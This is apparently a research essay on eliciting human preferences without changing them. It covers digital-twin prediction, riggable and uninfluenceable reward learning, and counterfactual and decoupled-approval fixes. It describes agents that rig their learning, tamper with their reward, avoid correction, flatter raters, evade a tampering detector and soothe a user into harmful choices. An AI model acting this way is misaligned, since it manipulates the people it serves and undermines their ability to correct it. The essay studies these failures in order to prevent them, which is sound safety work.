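A researcher could predict the villagers' answers about turbines instead of asking them. Armstrong intended prediction for almost every question, because the intervention map in *One-step hypothetical preferences* covers far more questions than anyone could ask.

If the system only predicts how a woman would react to the question about Neanderthals, she never hears it. She doesn't give a random answer and defend it later, or change her behaviour because she was asked. Prediction avoids every measurement effect that changes the person, as well as the constraint that only one intervention per window can come first.

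The system predicts what someone would say to a particular question, so the question's wording and timing still affect the answer. A perfect predictor would reproduce the anchor's effect on the students' offers for the keyboard. To get an offer without that effect, an elicitor has to predict the reaction to a question that leaves out the number. The system could also steer the result by choosing which predicted answer to use. If it gains from a high valuation of the violin, it could use the price it predicts for the evening, unless its learning rule removes the incentive.

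### Evidence that already exists

The least intrusive evidence about a person is whatever they have already produced, such as a record of their past choices. But someone may have influenced those choices too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. An elicitor who uses a purchase history should therefore find out who chose what the person saw.

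*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) proposes a way to infer preferences without a record of choices. Suppose a robot enters a living room and finds an intact vase where people walk past every day. If they didn't care about the vase, somebody would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that it should be careful. The paper's algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, simulates how people might have acted before the robot arrived and favours reward functions that would explain the room's present state. In small simulated environments, it learned to avoid unwanted side effects and to do some tasks that nobody had requested. Simulating every possible past is feasible only in very simple worlds, so *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner et al., 2021) uses models trained to work backwards from observations. Its algorithm reproduced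 a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state, although that state came from an agent already performing the skill optimally.

This method suits minimum modification because the person doesn't have to think about anything. But a room contains evidence only about preferences that would have changed it. Shah and colleagues point out that a room would look much the same whether or not people minded someone walking on the carpets. Nor can the method help with questions about Neanderthals. It also depends on when the robot observes the room, since a robot that had already tidied it for a month would be learning partly from its own work.

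Writing covers more subjects, but models have had trouble using it. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. Adding the posts didn't consistently improve the models' answers, and longer extracts didn't reliably reduce the error. The models often gave scores near the middle of the scale to people whose real scores were very high or very low. GPT-4 did better when it was given the person's actual trait scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. That suggests it could fill in the questionnaire but had trouble inferring traits from the posts. These are old models, and newer ones may read posts better. Even so, knowing that a villager is an extravert would reveal little about her view of turbines.

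### Simulating a named respondent

Many researchers now build digital twins, which are language models that receive one real person's records and answer new questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park et al., 2024) used transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how closely the participant's answers matched when they took the same questions again two weeks later. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, twins built from interviews scored 0.83 and models given only demographic facts scored 0.74, according to a summary in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026).

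The twins' accuracy varied widely between questions. Before any adjustment for inconsistency, they were right 89% of the time about why someone hadn't lived with both parents at 16. On whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on space exploration, they were right 33% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. An interview about someone's life is likely to bring up the answer to the first question, but many people rarely need an opinion on space spending.

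In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They gave the model people's answers to more than 500 questions, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and compared 164 outcomes with the model's predictions. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so it converts easily into points on a scale from 1 to 7.

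| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average miss on a 1–7 scale | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 1.5 points | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.5 points | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 1.6 points | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 2.2 points | 0.001 |

The 500 answers improved the model's ranking of people by score but barely brought its predictions closer to what each person said. The main results came from GPT-4.1. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

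Kinzinger and Hartmann got stronger results from existing records of 500 people in a long-running German household survey. On 183 questions withheld from the models, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590. More information about each person helped, though with diminishing returns, and the person's past answers worked better than a written summary of them. The correlation may be higher because the withheld questions came from the same survey as the answers given to the models. A person's job and household equipment probably predict other answers in such a survey better than they predict reactions in an unfamiliar experiment. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals are more like the unfamiliar experiment than the survey.

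Collecting the records can also modify the person. The interviews by Park and colleagues lasted two hours, and the 500 questions took people an average of 145 minutes. Putting someone through that to avoid asking about turbines modifies them more than the question would have. Kinzinger and Hartmann avoided this by using answers that the survey had collected anyway.

Models are much better at reproducing the answers of groups than of individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models people's demographic details and had them predict those people's answers to two large surveys. On the survey of American attitudes, no model beat a simple table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. On the survey of values in 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. But when asked for the probability of each answer,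 the models came close to matching the overall spread of American opinion.

Newer models do well on group averages too. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a specialised system got the direction of differences between groups right in 84.3% of cases, against 82.9% and 80.9% for the general models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On new questions, Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the three, and moving about 3% of answers to another option would have made its predicted distributions match the real ones.

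Good group predictions don't help much with minimum modification, which concerns one person's reaction. If half a village loves turbines and half hates them, a model can predict the split exactly and still be wrong about every villager. The models Chen and colleagues tested also exaggerated how much group membership determines opinion. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. A predictor with this fault would predict that a conservative villager holds the stereotypical conservative view of turbines.

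Twins also tend to be too uniform and too rational. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a well-known experiment but not in a new one the researchers designed, probably because the model's training data described the well-known one. This is a problem for estimating Armstrong's map, which is supposed to include the contradictions that wording and timing produce. A simulated map might exaggerate the famous effects and omit the ones nobody has written about.

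### Why perfect prediction would not be enough

Even if a system had none of these faults and could predict everything a person would do, Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences would still apply. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer knows the complete behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to recover both $R$ and $p$.

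Any reward function will fit, because there is always some planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Scientists normally exclude such contrived explanations by preferring simple ones, but this doesn't solve the problem here. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The reversed pair predicts exactly the same actions as the original, and its description is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who tries to get what they want from someone who has the opposite wishes and always acts against those wishes. It may even favour the absurd account that she wants nothing and simply behaves this way, because that account requires only a description of her behaviour, while a sensible account also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how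 large those mistakes are.

Their poker example makes the result less abstract. Alice has to decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. Her cards are so good that she would almost certainly win, but Bob is playing as if his were better. She might want his money, or she might be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. If she wants money, let winning be worth 1, losing -1 and folding 0, and reverse the first two if she wants Bob to win. With invented probabilities, her decision could come about in either of these ways:

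- She wants money and trusts the cards, which give her a 90% chance of winning. Calling is worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, so she calls.
- She wants Bob to win and trusts his confidence, which gives her a 10% chance of winning. Calling is worth $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.8$, so she calls.

An observer could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but this would reveal her motive only to someone who already assumes that she tries to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and argue that people who agree about one another's motives must share many such assumptions.

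People can infer preferences from behaviour every day because they bring assumptions that the behaviour doesn't supply. A language model trained on human writing has probably learned many of the same assumptions, so its guess about Alice may be as sensible as a neighbour's. The theorem allows for this, but it implies that more observations of Alice can't show whether the assumptions are right.

A reply to a question is also behaviour, so a system that correctly predicts a villager will say "I wouldn't mind" hasn't shown that she wouldn't mind. Armstrong's normative assumption, that preferences are judgements inside mental models, helps only if the system represents those judgements, and a predictor trained only on replies may never represent them.

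### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Combining what people do with what they say they want might fill the gap. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the two in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. First, 1,396 participants stated how important seven qualities of an AI system's answers were to them, such as being factual or creative. They then held several conversations. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and participants rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

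Length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points. Participants' stated priorities had little detectable relation to the text features that the researchers had chosen to represent each quality. For example, people who especially valued factual answers didn't reliably reward answers with more numbers and names. But they did tend to prefer models that other participants perceived as factual. So stated priorities were more informative about the impressions people preferred than about features a program can count.

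The researchers learned more about length from more specific statements. Participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict this.

Relying on either source alone could mislead a designer. Stated priorities would show that people want factual answers, but not how long those answers should be. A designer who relied on ratings would conclude that people want long answers. But participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, so they may have rated long answers highly because they like detail, or because they want facts and take length as a sign of them. If length is only a sign of facts to them, an assistant that padded its answers would score well while giving people nothing they wanted. The Alice example has the same problem, and asking whether someone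 would like a shorter answer is an easy way to make progress on it.

Personal information hardly improved predictions in PRISM. A model that treated everyone alike correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred 65.8% of the time. Adding information about the individual improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved it by 1.11. Participants differed in stable ways, especially in how much they preferred longer answers, but most had only about six conversations, too few to estimate any one person's tastes. Estimates from two halves of each person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 on average. A record of thousands of choices might support much better predictions.

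### What goes wrong when nobody asks

A person who is asked a question can object to it, correct a misunderstanding or change their answer. They may be unable to do any of this when a system predicts their reaction instead, because they may never find out about the prediction. If a music service wrongly predicts that a listener dislikes jazz and never plays any, she has no chance to skip it or enjoy it. Her listening record then contains no jazz, which looks like evidence that the prediction was right.

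The twins that Peng and colleagues tested were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A system that stopped asking would therefore misjudge poorer and less educated people more often, and they would have no chance to correct it.

Asking often does little harm compared with the error in predicting. In the health trials, questions had little or no average effect on behaviour, whereas the twins' predictions were off by about a quarter of the scale. These findings concern different things, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it makes it hard to justify predicting someone's answer to a familiar question when they could give it themselves. Prediction makes more sense when the question is likely to create an opinion, or when the elicitor needs far more first reactions than anyone could give.

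### Checking the predictor with a few real questions

An elicitor can use a system to predict most reactions and ask a small random sample of people to find out how good the predictions are. The system should commit to its predictions before anyone answers. Each person in the sample should get only one question, so that every answer is the first in its window. The elicitor should choose whom and what to ask, because the system could choose easy cases. The questions also need to be as unfamiliar to the system as the ones the elicitor wants to predict. Otherwise, the system may pass the test because it has read about the topics.

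The answers can then correct an average. If $N$ people have a prediction $\hat{y}$ and $n$ of them also give a real answer $y$, the corrected average is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{asked}}(y_j - \hat{y}_j)$$

Suppose a system predicts that a village's 400 adults would rate the turbines 5.0 out of 7 on average. The researcher asks 40 of them, and their answers average 0.6 lower than the system's predictions for them. The corrected estimate for the village is 4.4, and the other 360 adults haven't heard the question.

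The number of questions this saves depends on the correlation $r$ between predictions and answers. If the elicitor rescales the predictions to fit the answers and $N$ is much larger than $n$, the variance falls to about $1 - r^2$ of what it would be with the answers alone. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.197, which would reduce the number of questions needed by only 4%. Kinzinger and Hartmann found a correlation of 0.590, which would reduce it by 35%. They also describe work on product choices that combined simulated and real answers and needed 25% to 80% less survey data. With a weak predictor, it may be better to ask a few people. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer of their twins was about as accurate as the average of a random sample of ten humans.

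Correcting an average doesn't correct the prediction for any particular villager. If the system is badly wrong about 30 out of 100 people in the sample, the elicitor can expect it to be badly wrong about roughly 21% to 39% of the others, but won't know which ones. When an error would seriously harm someone, such as the villager whose house is nearest the ridge, the elicitor should ask that person directly. The elicitor should leave those answers out of the random check, since people with the most at stake may be unusually hard or easy to predict.

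Some questions are so upsetting or so likely to create an opinion that an elicitor wouldn't want to ask them of even a small sample. Prediction is most useful for these questions, but nobody can check it directly. The elicitor can test the predictor on milder questions about the same subject, and should trust it less the more the real question differs from the ones it got right.

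## Removing the system's reason to steer the answer

A system that predicts a person's answer doesn't have to ask them the question, but it can still search its predictions for the answer that benefits it most. The present-buying system had an incentive to price the violin in the evening because the price it recorded counted towards its own score.

Any system that tries to maximise a reward function it is still learning has a reason to steer the answer. Suppose a family will tell a household robot either to keep the house tidy, which it can do almost perfectly, or to amuse the children, which it does badly. The robot can raise its expected score by getting better at amusing children or by making the family more likely to ask for tidiness. An instruction to maximise the score doesn't favour the first method over the second.

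Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, express what such a system maximises as

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

A history $h_n$ is the record of the system's $n$ actions and what it observed after each one. The policy $\pi$ is how it chooses actions, and the prior $\xi$ gives the probability it assigns to each possible environment before it starts. The learning process $\rho$ turns a history into a probability for each reward function $R$. For each history, the formula averages the scores from all the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, and then averages the results over histories. The system's actions affect the history, which appears both in $R(h_n)$, which measures how well the system did, and in $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$, which determines what counts as doing well.

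### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

A learning process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the world that the system's actions can't alter. *Uninfluenceable agents*, an earlier post, has the same idea of an outside fact that the agent doesn't control. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives a probability for each reward function in each environment $\mu$, such that

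$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The system uses its history to work out which environment it is probably in, and the environment determines the reward function. The history is only evidence, just as a blood test can reveal a person's blood type but can't change it.

Unriggable is a weaker condition. Let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the average of the reward functions that the system might end up with after history $h_n$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, after any partial history $h_m$, the sum

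$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The system may expect to learn something, but it can't expect its choice of actions to move the average result. *Learning and manipulating learning* connects this with conservation of expected evidence, the principle that nobody can expect in advance that new evidence will move their beliefs in a particular direction. A doctor who puts the chance of flu at 30% can't order a test in the expectation that it will raise that figure on average, because the possible rises and falls balance out. If the sum does depend on the policy, the process is riggable.

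### A child asks a parent for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child will score 10 after hearing "banker" and 1 after hearing "doctor". Throughout the example, the learning process stays the same and only the child's beliefs about the parents vary.

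If the child knows that the parents agree, and thinks they are equally likely to favour banking or medicine, the process is uninfluenceable. The rule $\eta$ assigns the banker reward function $R_B$ to the world where both parents favour banking, and the doctor reward function $R_D$ to the world where both favour medicine. Asking either parent reveals which world the child is in.

Now suppose the parents' views are independent, so that each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Whichever parent the child asks, the child has a 1/2 chance of hearing "banker" and the average reward function is $(R_B + R_D)/2$, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because in one of the four possible worlds the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of $R_B$ without knowing what the father thinks, so $\eta$ would have to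 assign $R_B$ to this world. A child who asks the father becomes certain of $R_D$, so $\eta$ would also have to assign $R_D$ to it, and it can't assign both. In this world, the child's choice of parent determines the career, although the child can't tell in advance which career each choice leads to.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is now riggable, and the child asks the mother because that earns a score of 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this isn't really learning, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

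The same questions can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on what information the system has about the people answering them. A company might test its elicitation process using a system with no information about its users and find the process unriggable, but that finding may no longer hold once the system has read the users' messages. A system that can predict people's answers doesn't have to disturb them as often, but it can also choose a question to get a particular answer.

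A riggable process can even make a system act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking the father is better whichever career is right, since it scores 10 instead of 9 judged by $R_B$ alone, and 1 instead of 0 judged by $R_D$ alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system with an unriggable process never makes a certain sacrifice of this kind. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice if its answers were matched to other, suitably chosen reward functions.

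### Why unriggable is not enough

The paper's chess example shows how a system can still exploit an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its reward function is supposed to favour the side it plays. Before the toss, however, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. The chance of getting the reward function that favours white is 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded when its own side fails to win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the reward functions and then deliberately loses.

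The swap doesn't show up in the average result because the average leaves out which goal goes with which circumstances. The same could happen with people. Suppose half of a company's users want short answers and half want long ones, and the system gives each user the opposite of what they asked for. The company would still record an even split, so an auditor who checked only the totals would find nothing wrong, even if the system scored better by misreading everyone.

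In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong says that processes that are unriggable but influenceable are specific and unstable, and generally collapse if the agent can gain extra information. In the example of the child with independent parents, suppose the child overhears what the mother would say before deciding whom to ask. The child asks her if she would say "banker", but if she would say "doctor", the child asks the father, who has an even chance of saying "banker". This raises the probability of ending up with $R_B$ from 1/2 to 3/4, and the child's expected score from 5.5 to 7.75.

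The rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable has a partial converse. Given a large enough set of environments, Armstrong and colleagues can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history. The constructed process can have strange reward functions. For the child with independent parents, one construction assigns $\frac{3}{2}R_B - \frac{1}{2}R_D$ to the world where both parents favour banking, so the child would gain by doing badly at medicine. The constructed process also leads to the same behaviour as the original, so if it replaced the process in the chess example, the agent would still throw its games. A designer who has shown that a process is uninfluenceable therefore still needs to check that it learns the facts people meant it to learn.

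### The reward that would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues describe a fix that works for any learning process, and explain it with the example of an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the process is uninfluenceable, because the agent can't change what was written. If they tell it to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself.

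People could instead tell the agent to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if they hadn't switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from this about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The process is uninfluenceable again, even though nobody had written anything when the agent started.

To apply this to a learning process $\rho$, the designer chooses a fixed default policy $\pi$, such as staying switched off or asking one plain question. For each environment, the repaired process uses the reward functions that $\rho$ would have produced if the system had followed that policy:

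$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

For the violin, the default could be a plain question asked at a random hour, which would get an average valuation of 5.5. The system may still ask in the evening, mention the handiwork and get an answer of 8. But its score is now the 5.5 it expects the plain question would have got, minus the price of 4, so it scores 1.5 either way and no longer gains from the higher answer.

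A default in which the system stays switched off would often be useless for eliciting preferences. The woman who had never thought about Neanderthals would have written nothing in her envelope, because nobody would have asked her. To learn her reaction, an elicitor needs a default that includes a question, and has to choose the question's wording and timing. Armstrong's three restrictions are a reasonable way to choose them. The question can be short, fall within the window and come before anything else the system says.

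### What the agents did in the gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas by turning the child's problem into a computer game on a 12-square grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. The banker reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer is final. If it asks nobody, it treats both reward functions as equally likely.

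The experiment compared a standard agent, which used this rule, with a counterfactual agent whose default policy was to go straight to the mother, so her answer defined the correct reward function. Each agent was trained 1,000 times by trial and error, and its score approached the values below.

| What the agents believe about the parents | What the standard agent does | Score by its own rule | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
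|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

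Even when the standard agent can predict with certainty that the mother will say "banker", it walks to her and back to hear the answer, because its rule makes the banker reward function certain only once she has answered. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and saves four turns. Armstrong and colleagues use the standard agent's detour as an example of a system giving up reward with certainty. An elicitor that behaved this way would also disturb someone for no reason.

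When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them, because until it asks, it can count half of the banker's 10 points, for a nominal score of $5 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Judged by the answer the mother would have given, it has wasted a turn. An elicitor who judged systems only by how little they bothered people would approve of this agent because it asks no questions, even though it ignores what everyone wants.

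When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. That would be a sensible saving if the parents always agreed, but they disagree half the time. Its true average is

$$\tfrac14(9.7) + \tfrac14(0.7) + \tfrac12(-0.3) = 2.45$$

The counterfactual agent spends two more turns reaching the mother and gets 5.0.

These true scores depend on the choice of default policy. If the designers had chosen the father's answer as the standard, the standard agent's 5.2 in this case would also have been its true score. The experiment shows that the repaired agent follows the designated parent, but it doesn't justify designating the mother. A real elicitor has to justify a similar choice between a person's morning and evening selves.

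Armstrong and colleagues also propose an algebraic fix that adds a correction to the learned reward function after each action, so that no action changes the expected result. This removes riggability without having to specify what would have happened otherwise. But the corrections can produce reward functions that nobody proposed. Suppose the default action guarantees $R_B$, and another action selects $R_B$ or $R_D$ by a coin toss. If the agent tosses the coin and gets $R_B$, the corrected reward function is $\frac{3}{2}R_B - \frac{1}{2}R_D$, so the agent again benefits from doing badly at medicine.

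### Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) approached the same problem by asking which parts of its surroundings a system has a reason to influence. One concern was feedback tampering, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. The survey distinguishes this from wireheading, where a system rewrites the code of its own reward function. A system that can't change that code might still be able to flatter the person who supplies its training data.

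Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The system can have a reason to tamper with its future reward function only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that function to its reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because the influence along it might be too weak to matter. The absence of a path rules out the incentive only if the diagram is accurate.

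In one example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change it directly. A standard agent sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to their maximum and collects both.

One way to prevent this is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, even if that function might later change. This removes the reason to install an easier goal, but may give the agent a reason to keep the goal it has. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its present reward function will always control its actions, it has no reason to avoid or seek out the user. The user corrects it on its way, and it collects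 diamonds. Armstrong sought a similar indifference in 2015.

The system could also treat the user's wishes as a hidden fact and their answers as evidence about it. If a woman's preference exists before anyone asks her, the system gains nothing by getting her to misreport it. But this works only if the system knows how its behaviour affects her answers. If she praises a meal because the system has been pleading for praise, it needs to give her words less weight. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers have to specify how wishes relate to answers, since the system never observes the wishes. The usual assumption, that people act more or less rationally on what they want, doesn't cover answers that the system has corrupted.

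They also examine the counterfactual repair, with diagrams that make its assumptions easier to see. One assumption is that the person's answers affect the world only through what the system does with them. This fails if the person tells a friend what they answered and then feels committed to it.

### Rating an action the system didn't take

A causal diagram can show that a design has no incentive to tamper, but designers still need a way to train such a system. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider a personal assistant that regularly asks whether its user is satisfied. It could learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for instance by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings. In their method, the assistant draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the user to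 rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose the assistant can help or flatter. The user would rate helping 5 and flattery 1, but flattery puts the user in such a good mood that any rating given right afterwards rises by 10. If the assistant asks about what it has just done, flattery scores 11 and helping 5, so training makes it flatter more. Under decoupled approval, an assistant that flatters with probability $p$ receives an average rating of $5 + 10p$ when it asks about helping and $1 + 10p$ when it asks about flattery. The good mood raises both ratings equally, so helping stays 4 points ahead for any $p$.

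Uesato and colleagues prove that this works whenever tampering adds the same amount to every rating. But suppose the assistant persuades the user that flattery is valuable, so only ratings of flattery gain the extra 10 points. Flattery then averages $1 + 10p$ against 5 for helping, so it scores higher when $p$ is above 0.4. An assistant that rarely flatters would still learn to stop, but one that already flatters half the time would learn to do it more. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and suspect that the method can tolerate them if they are rare enough.

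This limitation is serious for eliciting preferences. A good mood may raise every rating about equally, but persuading someone of a view raises their rating of that view more than their other ratings. Decoupled approval therefore gives better protection against a system that cheers people up than against one that changes what they want.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game where an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could tamper with its feedback by pushing them. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected very few apples. A policy-gradient agent that optimised immediate approval of its actions tampered in 18% of episodes, and decoupling lowered this to 6%. An agent whose feedback didn't pass through the blocks also disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the remaining tampering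 was probably mostly accidental.

The results fit the theory well, but the agents were pushing blocks, and a trained network supplied the approval. The experiment doesn't show how often people would misjudge actions they never saw the system take, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder to rate.

They also tried penalising tampering whenever a detector flagged it. The detector had caught all the tampering by a standard agent trained without it. But the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A detector can help when the system has no reason to evade it, but if the reason to tamper remains, training also rewards tampering in ways the detector misses.

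### What remains after the incentive is gone

In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong considers manipulation dealt with once the AI system can't influence the learning process. This is largely right for steering, if the process really is uninfluenceable and learns the intended facts. But an uninfluenceable process doesn't give the system a reason to avoid measurement effects, so an elicitor still needs the three restrictions.

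Uninfluenceable systems can also have a reason to ask too much. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate a user about their preferences, since learning them sooner helps it choose better actions. In the gridworld with independent parents, the counterfactual agent could take the money without asking anyone and get an average reward of 4.9. Asking the mother raises the average to 5.0, so the agent disturbs her for a gain of 0.1. If the designers subtracted 0.2 from its reward for every question, it would leave her alone. A designer who wants minimum modification has to include such a penalty, because the agent otherwise gives no weight to the mother's time and peace of mind.

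Even a fixed reward function can reward changing people. If it gives points for every satisfied customer, the system can earn them by improving the service or by lowering customers' expectations, and it may do either without affecting how it learned its goal. Everitt and colleagues treat the related problem of giving a reward function false information about the state of the world separately from tampering with the function itself. An elicitor should therefore examine how the reward function scores people's future reactions, as well as how the system learned it.

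The counterfactual repair also depends on an estimate, since nobody can observe the answer a person would have given if the system had stayed off. Everitt and colleagues argue that a system can learn to estimate that answer if the same stable causes produce people's answers whether the system is on or off. That is plausible for the first question of the week, but much less so after the system has advised someone for five years, because without that advice the person might have had different friends and a different job. If the system also chooses how to estimate the missing answer, it may have a new reason to prefer whichever method predicts a goal that is easy to achieve.

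An elicitor can keep the estimate closer to reality by sometimes carrying out the default policy. A fixed script would ask a random group of people the plain question, and the system would learn only from their answers, though it would talk freely to everyone else. Uesato and colleagues describe a similar separation in Armstrong's earlier work on question-answering systems, where outputs that a human supervisor sees never become training feedback. The random group gives the system real answers that it hasn't influenced, but the system still has to predict what each person outside the group would have said.

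A good estimate can still lead the system to ignore a person. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent may disregard an actual correction if the person wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Suppose a man learns from his assistant that his favourite fish is endangered and tells it to stop ordering the fish. If he would not have learned this without the assistant, then under the counterfactual rule the assistant keeps ordering. The rule treats his new information like the effects of a sales pitch, because both came from the system.

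Letting people overrule the learning process would solve his problem, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable. If the man can tell the assistant to follow a new rule, the assistant can change its own expected goal by making that instruction more or less likely. They conclude that making a process uninfluenceable takes a lot of rigorous work in advance, including defining ordinary terms such as "asking" and "parent".

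Another of Armstrong's examples shows why "asking" needs a definition. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot controls access to the private part of a forum and earns its reward by admitting users who know the password. The process is uninfluenceable as long as the bot can only request the password. But if it can send users any message, it can include the password in its request and then admit everyone who types it back. To rule this out, a designer has to specify what a request may contain, and would have to do the same for every question a more general system might ask.

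Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the system uses an uninfluenceable process but plans as though people will never change that process. People could then change it, and the system would have no reason to stop or encourage them. The process might still be riggable by Armstrong's definition, but the system wouldn't plan to exploit that. It would still plan for what it might learn about people's wishes, because it ignores only changes to the process itself. If the process caused problems, people could replace it with one that always returns the system's current reward function, but the system would then stop preparing for corrections to its goal. In the rocks and diamonds example, an agent that plans only by its current reward function may spend several turns moving rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out after the user corrects it. A family might accept that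 waste in return for a robot that lets them change their minds, but would have less reason to accept it if the first goal led to something nobody could undo.

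## Limiting influence when learning continues during use

Over months of use, a person's preferences will change, and their assistant will cause some of the changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food, and the assistant can't honour both of her requests.

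The case gets harder if the assistant learns from Alice's satisfaction. It may find that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. If it then soothes her, she eats badly without guilt and truthfully reports that she is satisfied. The Alice who made the first request might be horrified. An uninfluenceable learning process wouldn't solve this, because someone would still have to decide which Alice it should learn from.

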